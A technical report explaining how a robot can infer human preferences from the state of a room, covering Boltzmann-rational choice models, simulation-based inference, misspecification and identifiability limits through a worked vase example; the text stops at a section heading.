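# When can preferences be recovered from the state of the world? Limits of inferring rewards by simulating the past

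## Inferring what people want from the state they leave behind

Reward inference from the state of the world lets a machine learn what people want from the condition of their surroundings, without having watched anyone act. In the standard example, a household robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been moving around for some time. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break anything on the way. A fragile vase stands intact in the middle of the floor, where people walk. If Alice had paid it no attention, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can therefore infer that she took care to walk around the vase, and that it should do the same.

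*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) used this example to address a gap in how designers instruct machines. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and it gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. The reward must therefore cover both the task and a far longer list of things not to do. People overlook that list because their surroundings already satisfy it, which also makes those surroundings evidence of what people want. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that someone wants apples picked. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have arranged.

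Some preferences leave no such mark. The room in the example also has carpets, and Shah and colleagues note that the robot would find much the same state whether or not Alice likes walking on them. Jeon and colleagues describe a carpet that shows wear. If it is pristine and lies on a convenient route, people must have walked around it. The carpets differ only in whether footsteps leave a trace, so what a robot can learn depends on the physics of the room as well as on Alice.

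### States, histories and rewards

A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where Alice is, where the vase is, and whether it is whole. The *observed state* is the one the robot finds on arrival. A *history* is a sequence of states and actions that ends in the observed state. The *environment dynamics* are the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. For example, if Alice steps onto the vase, it will almost certainly be broken in the next state.

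A *reward function* gives each state a number for how much the person wants it. Shah and colleagues use a weighted sum of features, $r(s;\theta)=\theta^{\top}f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists measurable facts about the state, such as the number of broken vases, and $\theta$ lists the weights. A large negative weight on broken vases means Alice strongly dislikes breakage. Learning her preferences in this setting means learning $\theta$.

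Weights alone do not produce behaviour. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *human model* is the assumed rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy. The usual choice is a *Boltzmann-rational* person, who takes better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

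Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better option. The person makes a mistake less often when it would lose them more reward. With $\beta=1$ and two actions to choose from, they pick the better one about 52 per cent of the time if the $Q$ values differ by 0.1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if they differ by 5.

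Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for this rule. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of all the choice probabilities that fit this description, those given by the Boltzmann rule have the greatest entropy, which means they assume the least beyond it.

The rule has two versions, and later results depend on which one a study uses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reserves the name "Boltzmann-rational" for the version in which $Q$ is the value of an action if every later choice is optimal. Shah and colleagues use the other version, *maximum causal entropy*, in which the person's later choices are also noisy and $Q$ takes that noise into account. A person modeled this way stays farther from the vase, because a later slip on a route right beside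 it could break it.

### The probability of a state

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* that IRL methods normally start from rich observations. The observer may know the person's whole policy or, most commonly, have recordings of the states they passed through and the actions they took. Some methods use only averages of features along those paths, or noisy readings of each state. But the robot in the room has only one state, from the end of one history, and it saw no actions. Shah and colleagues call this task "IRL from a single state".

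Their solution is to consider every history that could have led to the observed state. Let time 0 be the moment the robot arrives and let Alice have acted for $T$ steps before that. The probability of the observed state $s_0$, given weights $\theta$, is

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor, $p(s_{-T})$, is the probability that the room started in a given state. The robot may know the starting state, or it may have to assign probabilities to many possible ones. The factor $\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)$ is the human model, which gives the probability that a person with weights $\theta$ would take action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. It is the only factor that depends on the weights. The factor $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the environment dynamics, and it rules out impossible histories,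 such as one in which Alice treads on the vase and the vase survives. The product of these factors along a history is the probability of that history. The formula sums over histories because the robot does not know which one took place.

The formula reproduces the informal argument about the vase. If $\theta$ gives broken vases no weight, a good share of the probability falls on histories that cross the room directly and end with a broken vase, which leaves less for the intact vase. If $\theta$ penalises breakage, nearly all the probability falls on histories that go round the vase. The intact vase is therefore more probable under the second set of weights, and this difference is the only evidence that $\theta$ penalises breakage.

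The sum is long because even with five possible actions and ten steps, Alice could have chosen among nearly ten million sequences. In small worlds, Shah and colleagues avoid listing them by using a recursion that works through time step by step and also yields the gradient for adjusting $\theta$. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) judged the exact approach feasible in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of squares, and used learned models for anything more complex.

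Jeon and colleagues proposed a variant that treats the end state as something Alice chose directly, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the average reward over all histories that lead to it. Shah and colleagues sum over histories instead, so each additional route into a state makes it more probable. Averaging removes this effect. For a person who wants nothing in particular, the variant therefore makes every end state equally likely, even one that the physics of the room almost never produces. As a result, it can lead to the inference that Alice chose a condition that careless behaviour would have brought about anyway. The original formula guards against this error, provided that its model of the dynamics is right.

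Shah and colleagues assumed known dynamics and hand-written features, and called these assumptions unrealistic. They saw no way to avoid them when given only a single state, because a robot that does not know how a room changes by itself can hardly tell which parts of it a person brought about. The method also misses preferences that the world satisfies without human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but no human policy put it there, so its presence is not evidence that they want it.

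### Fitting a simulator to data

Statisticians face a more general form of this problem. Many scientific models are computer programs that take in parameters and produce artificial data, partly at random. Running such a program is easy, and *simulation-based inference* is the harder task of working backwards from real data to the parameters behind them.

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce it with a thrown ball. Someone throws a ball with a fixed force at an unknown angle, a tailwind of varying strength carries it along, and an observer records only how far it went. The *prior* is what the observer believes about the angle beforehand, expressed as probabilities. The *likelihood* is the probability of the recorded distance for a given angle. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities after the observer has taken the distance into account, and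 Bayes' theorem ties the three together:

$$p(\theta \mid x)\;\propto\;p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The posterior for a 13-metre throw has two peaks, because a flat throw and a steep one can both land at that distance, while one in between would go further. A single best guess would not show that both are possible.

The likelihood is hard to compute because it requires summing over everything the observer did not see. For the ball, that is only the wind, but for a realistic simulator it may be thousands of random quantities. Simulation makes it possible to infer the parameters without evaluating the likelihood. Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018), in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, start with the simplest case, in which the data are discrete. The method draws a parameter value from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the value only if the simulated data match the real data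 exactly. Values that often produce the real data are kept more often, so the kept values follow the exact posterior. This does not work with continuous data, because an exact match never occurs.

*Approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC) relaxes the demand for a match:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value.
3. Measure the distance between the simulated data and the observed data.
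4. Keep the value if the distance is below a chosen tolerance, and repeat.

A small tolerance gives an accurate posterior but rejects nearly all the simulations. Raising the tolerance keeps more of them but makes the posterior too spread out, and in the limit the posterior is the same as the prior.

Distances also stop being useful when the data consist of many numbers, because even the correct parameters will almost never reproduce a thousand measurements closely. Practitioners therefore run the inference on *summary statistics*, which are shorter descriptions of the data. A summary is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information the data contain about the parameters. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, observe that summaries in practice often lose some of this information. Scientists sometimes deliberately leave out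 aspects of the data that the simulator is known to get wrong.

*Neural posterior estimation* (NPE) replaces the accept-or-reject step with a neural network:

1. Draw many parameter values from the prior and run the simulator once for each.
2. Train a network that takes in simulated data, or a summary of them, and puts out a probability distribution over parameters. Training minimises the average of $-\log q(\theta \mid x)$, so the network learns to give high probability to the values that actually produced each data set.
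3. Feed the observed data to the trained network and read off the posterior.

Once trained, the network handles new observations without further simulation. But all of its training data come from the simulator, and Kelly and colleagues stress that good performance on held-out simulations does not guarantee good performance on real data that differ from the simulations.

The room with the vase fits this scheme part by part.

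| General term | Thrown ball | Room with the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Angle of the throw | Reward weights $\theta$ |
| Simulator | Flight of the ball in a random wind | Human model and environment dynamics |
| What nobody observed | The wind | The history |
| Data | Distance | The observed state $s_0$ |

Shah and colleagues drew the connection themselves: they classed their problem as an instance of inverse reinforcement learning from summary data, the problem that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski had formulated. In that problem a *summary function* stands between the observer and the path a person took, and the observer sees only its output, for example the length of a commute from which one would like to learn the commuter's taste in scenery. The likelihood of a summary $y$ is a sum over paths $\xi$:

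$$p(y \mid \theta)=\sum_{\xi}P(y \mid \xi)\,P(\xi \mid \theta)$$

If the summary function keeps only the last state of the path, $P(y \mid \xi)$ equals one for paths that end in the observed state and zero for all others, and the sum over paths reduces to the formula for $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ above. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also gave an ABC version for cases where the sum is too long. It simulates paths, summarises them in the same way, and compares the results with the observed summaries.

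The two set-ups differ in ways that affect how much one can learn. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski allow for many summaries from independent episodes, whereas the robot has one state. They also assume that the person behaves optimally, while Shah and colleagues assume noisy choice. In the robot's case, information can also be lost at two points. The state may not preserve everything about the history that produced it, which no analyst can control. If the robot then reduces the state to a few features, it may discard evidence that the state still contained.

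### Three ways to fail

This kind of inference can go wrong because even unlimited data would not determine what people want, because the available data are insufficient, or because the simulator is wrong. Each problem has a different remedy.

Skalse and Abate call a reward function *partially identifiable* when several reward functions remain consistent with a source of data even in the limit of infinite data. For the robot, infinite data would mean an endless supply of rooms that Alice had left behind, which would reveal the exact probability of every end state. Two reward functions that give the same probabilities would still be indistinguishable. For example, adding the same number to the reward of every state raises the value of all Alice's options equally over a fixed number of steps, so she behaves as before. This ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial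 Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that ambiguity does not matter if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same outcome in use. Ambiguity about whether Alice dislikes marks on the carpet does matter when a robot with muddy wheels has to choose a route, because the compatible reward functions can favour different routes.

A *weak posterior* is one that differs little from the prior because the particular data carry little information. For two candidate sets of weights, Bayes' theorem gives

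$$\frac{p(\theta_1 \mid s_0)}{p(\theta_2 \mid s_0)}=\frac{p(s_0 \mid \theta_1)}{p(s_0 \mid \theta_2)}\times\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}$$

If the first ratio on the right is 1.2, one room barely changes the robot's beliefs. Ten independent rooms with the same ratio would multiply the odds by about six, and a hundred would leave little doubt. Under partial identifiability, the ratio is exactly 1 for every possible state, so visiting more rooms doesn't help. The carpet that keeps no footprints could be an example of either case. If Alice's feelings about it have no effect on how she leaves the room, its weight in her reward is unidentifiable. If they send her on a detour, so that she is slightly less often at the door when the robot arrives, the room provides faint evidence. A single flat posterior can't distinguish between the two cases.

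*Misspecification* is a fault in the simulator. Skalse and Abate describe it with one function for how Alice's reward function really gives rise to the data and another for how the robot assumes it does. If the two differ, the robot infers a reward function that explains the data under its own assumption, and this reward function may not be Alice's. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The important question is how large an error in the human model, or in the dynamics, produces a serious error in the reward.

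More data do not help when the simulator is wrong, and they can make matters worse by adding confidence. Kelly and colleagues explain that when the simulator is correct, the posterior concentrates on the true parameters as data accumulate. When no parameter value reproduces the true distribution of the data, the posterior still concentrates under fairly general conditions, but on a *pseudo-true value*. This is the parameter value whose simulated distribution is closest to the real one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. ABC has its own pseudo-true value, the parameter value whose expected summaries are closest to those of the real data, so it changes with the choice of summary and distance.

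Deistler and colleagues recommend checking, before any inference, whether the real data fall within the range of what the simulator produces. This check would catch a gust that carries the ball beyond every simulated throw. It would not catch the error if the vase were steel and the robot's dynamics treated it as porcelain. An intact vase is well within the range of the robot's simulations, so the data would pass the check, and the robot would infer that Alice had been careful not to break the vase when she had no need to be. Seeing a thousand more rooms with intact steel vases would only make the robot more confident in that inference.

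## A worked calculation: what one intact vase can and cannot show

The whole inference can be done by hand for a much simpler version of the room. The example and its numbers are invented.

Alice crosses the room $T$ times. At each crossing she chooses between a short path, which breaks the vase, and a detour, which costs her 1 in effort. A broken vase costs her $w$, and $w$ is the only thing the robot wants to learn. She does not look ahead, so she compares a value of $-1$ for the detour with a value of $-w$ for the short path and ignores later crossings. The Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ then gives

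$$P(\text{detour}\mid w)=\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-w}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-1)}}$$

The robot starts with equal belief in two hypotheses, that Alice does not care about the vase ($w=0$) and that she does ($w=3$). She takes the detour with probability 0.881 if she cares, and still takes it with probability 0.269 if she does not, because her choices are noisy. The robot arrives and finds the vase intact.

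### Counting the crossings

If Alice crossed once, the intact vase means that she took the detour once. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she cares is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.881}{0.5\times 0.881+0.5\times 0.269}\approx 0.77$$

That is modest evidence. A broken vase would have been somewhat stronger evidence the other way, and would have lowered the probability to 0.14.

If Alice crossed five times, the intact vase means she took the detour every time. Each detour multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.881/0.269, or about 3.275. Five detours multiply the odds by about 377, which raises the probability that she cares to 0.997.

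The robot sees the same intact vase whether Alice crossed once or five times, so it assumes a number of crossings, $T$. Suppose that Alice crossed once and the robot assumes five crossings. It then assigns a probability of 0.3 per cent to her not caring about the vase, when the correct figure is 23 per cent. This false confidence comes entirely from the wrong $T$, since the robot's model of how Alice chooses is exactly right.

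The vase's position also matters. If it stands in a corner that neither path touches, it survives with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at 0.5 however many crossings Alice makes. A robot that does not know where Alice walked has to average over the possibilities. If it thinks the vase was equally likely to be on her route or off it, the probability that she cares rises to only 0.60 after one crossing.

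### Strong preference or reliable choice

So far the robot has known how reliably Alice picks the better option. Let a rationality factor $b$, which plays the part of $\beta$, multiply the difference in value:

$$P(\text{detour}\mid w,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(w-1)}}$$

An Alice with $b=1$ and $w=3$ has $b(w-1)=2$. So does an Alice with $b=2$ and $w=2$, who minds breakage less but chooses more reliably. Both take the detour with probability 0.881 at every crossing, so we cannot tell them apart however many rooms of this kind we observe. The pairs $b=0.5$, $w=5$ and $b=4$, $w=1.5$ fit equally well.

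If the robot knows that $b$ is positive, it can still learn that $w$ exceeds 1, meaning that Alice prefers the detour to a broken vase. Without that knowledge, it cannot learn even this, because an Alice with $b=-2$ and $w=0$, who does not mind breakage and tends to pick the worse option, also takes the detour with probability 0.881.

The ambiguity matters if, for example, the robot's own detour would lower the reward by 2.5 on Alice's scale. The robot should then go round the vase if $w=3$ and drive through it if $w=2$. Observing a second room, where the detour lowers Alice's reward by 3, would separate the two cases, since Alice would take that detour half the time if $w=3$ and about 12 per cent of the time if $w=2$. General theorems later in the report establish how much several environments can add.

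### Detours from habit

People also do things without weighing them up. Suppose that at each crossing, independently of the others, Alice keeps to the detour from habit with probability 0.8. Otherwise she chooses as before, with $b=1$. The probability of a detour becomes

$$P(\text{detour}\mid w)=0.8+0.2\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-1)}}$$

This is 0.854 if she does not care and 0.976 if she does. The two hypotheses now predict nearly the same behaviour, so an intact vase is weak evidence about which is true.

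| Situation | Chance of an intact vase if $w=0$ | Chance of an intact vase if $w=3$ | Posterior probability that Alice cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing, no habit | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.77 |
| Five crossings, no habit | 0.001 | 0.530 | 0.997 |
| Vase off her route | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One crossing, with habit | 0.854 | 0.976 | 0.53 |
| Five crossings, with habit | 0.454 | 0.886 | 0.66 |

A robot whose human model leaves out the habit will still calculate probabilities of 0.77 after one crossing and 0.997 after five. The correct figures are 0.53 and 0.66. When the model includes the habit, each detour multiplies the odds by only 1.14, so Alice would have to cross about 44 times without breaking the vase to justify a probability of 0.997.

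Even this assumes that the habit operates independently at each crossing. If it is instead a fixed trait, so that 80 per cent of people always take the detour out of habit and the rest always choose their route, the posterior never rises above about 0.54, however often Alice crosses, because a person with the trait would also take the detour every time.

The same arithmetic applies if Alice has no habit but a chair blocks the short path at 80 per cent of her crossings. Steinhardt and Evans warn about this kind of mistake in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models. An observer who wrongly believes that a person could have taken some action may conclude that the person strongly wants to avoid it. Mistakes about what the person knows lead to similar errors. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew it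 was closed infers that they wanted a walk.

Their worked example concerns a different Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. An observer who models her as optimal apart from random noise is very confident after six days that she does not care about the task. A second observer, who allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and so keep postponing things one wants to get done, never becomes confident of this. As with the five crossings, the first observer treats each repetition as further evidence about her preferences when something else explains all of them. When Alice does the task on the last day, the first observer's estimate returns to roughly where it began, because that observer can now explain the whole sequence only as random noise. The robot in the room may never see behavior that undoes its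 confidence in this way.

### A perfect fit at the wrong value

Now give the robot a very large number of rooms, each crossed once. In truth Alice does not care about vases ($w=0$) and has the habit described above. The robot's simulator has no habit in it, but the robot may now choose any value of $w$. It finds 85.4 per cent of the vases intact and looks for the weight that would produce this share:

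$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-1)}}=0.854\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w=1+\ln\frac{0.854}{0.146}\approx 2.76$$

The robot concludes that Alice would accept nearly three times the inconvenience of her usual detour to save a vase, when in fact she would accept none.

The value 2.76 is the pseudo-true value of $w$ for this simulator. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data, $P_\star$, to the simulator's distribution, $P_w$:

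$$w_\star=\arg\min_w D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\star\,\|\,P_w)$$

For a vase that is either intact or broken, let $p$ be the true share of intact vases and $q_w$ the share that the simulator predicts. The divergence is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=p\ln\frac{p}{q_w}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q_w}$$

It is zero when the two shares agree and positive otherwise. With $p=0.854$, it is 0 at $w=2.76$, about 0.003 at $w=3$, and 0.75 at the true value, $w=0$.

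The posterior moves to this minimum because the weight with the smallest divergence builds a growing lead in likelihood over every other weight as rooms are added. Over many rooms, the average log-likelihood per room approaches $p\ln q_w+(1-p)\ln(1-q_w)$, which is the negative of the divergence plus a term that does not depend on $w$. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study where the posterior goes when the model is misspecified, in 1966. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general convergence result for independent observations, which also covers models with infinitely many parameters. Their theorem requires that the prior give enough probability to the neighbourhood of the minimum and that the set of candidate distributions not be too complex.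 It also bounds how fast the posterior converges.

With a flat prior on $w$ and 1,000 rooms, the robot's 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.6 to 2.9. If it considers only the original two hypotheses, ten rooms typically give odds of about 1,800 to 1 in favour of $w=3$, although $w=0$ is true. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) describes how misplaced certainty grows in the same way when scientists fit imperfect models of electrical activity in cells. No parameter value fits their data perfectly, so careful researchers can find the remaining misfit. The robot has no misfit to find, because the divergence is exactly zero at $w=2.76$.

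One safeguard is a *posterior predictive check*, which Kelly and colleagues describe as widely used. The analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and compares summaries of them with the same summaries of the real data. Here 85 per cent of the vases are intact in both the simulated and the real rooms, so the check passes. It would also pass for rooms that Alice had crossed five times, since about 45 per cent of the vases would be intact under both the fitted model and the true process. The check would reveal the error in those rooms only if the habit were a fixed trait, because about 80 per cent of the vases would then survive.

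*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) recommends fitting the simulator, looking at what goes wrong, improving it and fitting it again, but notes that misspecification can be difficult to spot. In this example, the cycle would stop after the first round because there would be nothing to improve.

Some definitions would not count this simulator as misspecified. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* calls a model well-specified if some parameter value reproduces the true distribution of the data, and $w=2.76$ does that. But it also points out that labelling a quantity in a model "the utility function" does not make it the person's utility function. Here, the fitted $w$ is labelled Alice's dislike of breakage, but its value comes almost entirely from her habit. Skalse and Abate's broader definition does count the simulator as misspecified, because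 the simulator misrepresents how Alice's reward function gives rise to the data.

Adding a habit of unknown strength $h$ to the simulator removes the false confidence but does not recover $w$. The 85.4 per cent is consistent with $h=0.8$ and $w=0$, with $h=0.5$ and $w=1.88$, and with $h=0$ and $w=2.76$. The robot learns only that $w$ is at most 2.76. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes the same problem in a common method for fitting computer models. The method adds a flexible term for the gap between model and reality, so the distribution of the data no longer determines the model's parameters uniquely. The paper restores uniqueness by restricting the form of the gap. The equivalent for the robot would be outside knowledge of how strong habits usually are.

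The simulator can also make the more dangerous error of underestimating how much Alice cares about the vase. Suppose that she does care ($w=3$) but absent-mindedly walks the short path on 80 per cent of her crossings. She then takes the detour only 17.6 per cent of the time. A simulator that doesn't model habits would infer $w\approx-0.54$, and the robot would conclude that she prefers the vase broken.

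A wrong assumption does not always distort the answer. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example of fitting a curve through noisy measurements, an analyst who wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed can still recover the right curve, given enough data. That error concerns the scatter around the curve, but the habit changes how often Alice takes the detour, and the robot infers $w$ only from that frequency.

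### A room without a vase

Habit and care predict the same behaviour in every room with a vase, so separating them takes a different kind of data. Suppose a room has the same two paths, no vase, and a carpet that shows where Alice has walked. With nothing to break, an Alice without the habit has no reason to take the detour, however much she cares about vases, so she takes it only through noise, about 27 per cent of the time. An Alice with the habit takes it about 85 per cent of the time.

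If the carpet shows the route of a single crossing, a detour favours habit by about 3 to 1 and a short path favours care by 5 to 1. If it shows the shares of detours and short paths over many crossings, the robot can work out how strong the habit is from the empty room, put that into its simulator, and then solve for $w$ in the rooms with vases, which correctly gives 0.

Steinhardt proposes this kind of test. In his account, a good parameter value predicts well across many different situations, including ones unlike those used to fit it. He gives the example of a straight line fitted to part of a curve, where the slope depends on which part supplied the data. The inferred $w$ similarly depends on the room. In rooms where the detour has a penalty of 3, the simulator without habits would infer a weight of 4.45 for the same indifferent Alice who seemed to have a weight of 2.76. A real dislike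 of breakage would not grow with the length of the detour, so a robot that compared the two kinds of room would have reason to doubt its simulator.

The empty room helps only if Alice's habit also affects how she walks there. She may habitually walk around anything on the floor, without thinking about whether it matters. In the empty room she would have nothing to walk around, so the carpet would show 27 per cent detours, and the robot would wrongly attribute her behaviour in the room with the vase to care. Choosing a useful second room therefore requires some idea of what the first simulator might have left out.

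### The most that one state can reveal

Information theory puts a number on how much the robot can expect to learn from a room. One *bit* is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether Alice cares. The *entropy* $H$ of an observation measures, in bits, how uncertain its outcome is. The *mutual information* between $w$ and the observed state $s_0$ is the average amount by which seeing the state reduces uncertainty about $w$:

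$$I(w;s_0)=H(s_0)-H(s_0\mid w)$$

For one crossing without the habit, the vase is intact with probability 0.575 averaged over the two hypotheses, so its entropy is 0.984 bits. Once $w$ is known, an average of 0.684 bits remains, all of it from Alice's noisy choices. The difference, about 0.30 bits, is the information the vase gives about $w$. The habit reduces this to about 0.04 bits, and a vase off her route gives no information about $w$.

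From five crossings without habit, the robot learns only about 0.33 bits on average, although an intact vase would be almost conclusive evidence that Alice cares. Even if she does care, she slips at least once in five crossings nearly half the time, so the robot usually finds a broken vase, from which it learns much less.

No yes-or-no observation can carry more than 1 bit, and no observation with $n$ possible states can carry more than $\log_2 n$ bits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove the corresponding limit for a designer who sends a machine a message about what to pursue. A message of $k$ bits can convey at most $k$ bits about the designer's true reward function. The argument carries over if the state of the room takes the place of the message. Let $\hat w$ be whatever weight the robot infers from the state. Then

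$$I(w;\hat w)\;\le\;I(w;s_0)\;\le\;H(s_0)\;\le\;\log_2 n$$

The first step holds because processing an observation cannot add information about its cause. The second holds because the information an observation carries about anything else cannot exceed its own entropy, and the third because entropy is greatest when all $n$ states are equally likely. The limit applies to any method of inference if the state is the robot's only source of evidence about Alice.

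With a single vase, the ceiling is one bit, which is too little to pick out one of a thousand equally likely reward functions. That takes about 10 bits. A room with twenty objects, each whole or broken, has about a million possible states and a ceiling of 20 bits. But every object out of Alice's way raises the ceiling by a bit, even though the robot learns nothing from it about what she wants.

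## Theorems on what unlimited data can identify

By visiting enough of Alice's rooms, the robot could learn more than the one bit that a single vase can provide, but some questions about her preferences would stay open. The theorems mostly assume an observer who knows the person's whole policy. The robot has less information than this observer, so it cannot settle any question that the observer cannot.

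Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning formally in 2000, found the basic difficulty. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for a person who always acts optimally. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ hold those under the observed policy. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

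$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

Each row compares following the policy with taking action $a$ once and then following the policy. The compatible rewards therefore fill a whole region, which always includes $R=0$ because any behaviour is optimal for a person who is indifferent to everything. So an optimal person's behaviour cannot prove that she wants anything.

The Boltzmann rule closes this loophole, because an indifferent person would then choose uniformly at random. It leaves others open.

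### How ambiguity is inherited

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* treats a source of data as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to what an observer would know in the limit of infinite data. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. A method that fits the data perfectly will return a reward function in the true reward's group. Let $g$ map a reward function to whatever the robot needs, such as a route. The data suffice for that purpose when $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$.

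The paper then proves that anything computed from an object leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the object does. If $g(R)=h(f(R))$ for some function $h$, two rewards with the same $f$ must have the same $g$, because equal inputs to $h$ give equal outputs. Computing $g$ from $f$ can therefore merge groups of indistinguishable rewards but cannot split them.

What follows for the robot is a deduction from this proposition and not a theorem in the paper. The quantities form a chain:

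reward → policy → distribution of end states → one end state

If the starting state and dynamics are known, the policy determines the distribution of end states, so rewards that produce the same policy also produce the same distribution. The proposition does not strictly cover the step from this distribution to a single end state, because that state is a random draw. But if two rewards give every end state the same probability, observing one end state cannot distinguish them either.

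The ambiguity can grow at each link. Suppose that two routes lead to the door and Alice's footsteps leave no trace on either. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, she takes each route half the time when she is indifferent, and takes the right-hand one 88 per cent of the time when the left-hand one gives her 2 less reward. Anyone who knows her policy can tell these cases apart, but the robot can't, because it sees only that she is at the door.

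Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider $n$ states and $k$ actions, with an unknown reward for each of the $nk$ pairs. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so $n$ remain free. The count can be extended to end states, whose distribution from one starting state supplies at most $n-1$ numbers. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 unknowns. The policy leaves 20 of them open, while the end states generally leave at least 81. Rooms with other known starting states would add equations, but the total could not exceed the 80 that the policy supplies.

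### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

We can describe exactly which rewards lead to the same policy, but the description must allow rewards to depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$.

*Potential shaping* picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and moves reward between earlier and later steps. Whatever the action, the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ changes by

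$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose Alice can go from the hall straight to the garden for a reward of 5, or go through the kitchen, where she earns 0 for entering the kitchen and 10 for then entering the garden. The episode ends in the garden. With $\gamma=0.9$, the kitchen route is worth $0+0.9\times10=9$. Now shape the reward with a potential $\Phi$ that is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Alice then earns 9 for entering the kitchen and 0 for leaving it, so the route is still worth 9. An Alice with the first reward likes entering the garden from the kitchen, while an Alice with the second likes entering the kitchen, but both prefer the kitchen route by 4 and take it equally often.

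*Redistribution over successor states* changes the rewards of the possible next states but keeps their average for every state and action. Suppose that walking close to a shelf knocks a glass off it half the time. If a surviving glass is worth 2 and a broken one $-6$, the walk is worth $-2$ on average, and swapping the two rewards doesn't change that. Alice will therefore walk close to the shelf equally often whether she hates breakage or enjoys it, as long as nothing later depends on the glass. Redistribution also allows any reward for steps that the dynamics make impossible.

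*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An optimal person chooses the second of two states whether they are worth 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$, choosing once between them, picks the second 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 99.995 per cent in the second. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore detect the scaling. If $\beta$ is unknown, a lower $\beta$ can offset the scaling, as in the worked calculation.

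| Change to the reward | Optimal person | Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising person, known $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same policy | Same policy |
| Redistribution over successor states | Same policy | Same policy |
| Positive scaling | Same policy | Different policy, unless she is indifferent |
| Other changes that keep the best actions best | Same policy | Different policy |

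*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. The same holds for maximum causal entropy policies. An observer who sees histories instead of the policy also learns nothing about the rewards of steps that the person can never reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite worlds to general state and action spaces. It shows that, with a fixed start and fixed dynamics, the reward is determined up to shaping and changes on steps that occur with probability zero.

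A person who makes mistakes reveals more about her preferences than one who makes none, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how much was at stake. This inference depends entirely on the assumed form of the noise in her choices, so a wrong model of her behavior can lead to wrong conclusions about her preferences.

### What a list of features assumes away

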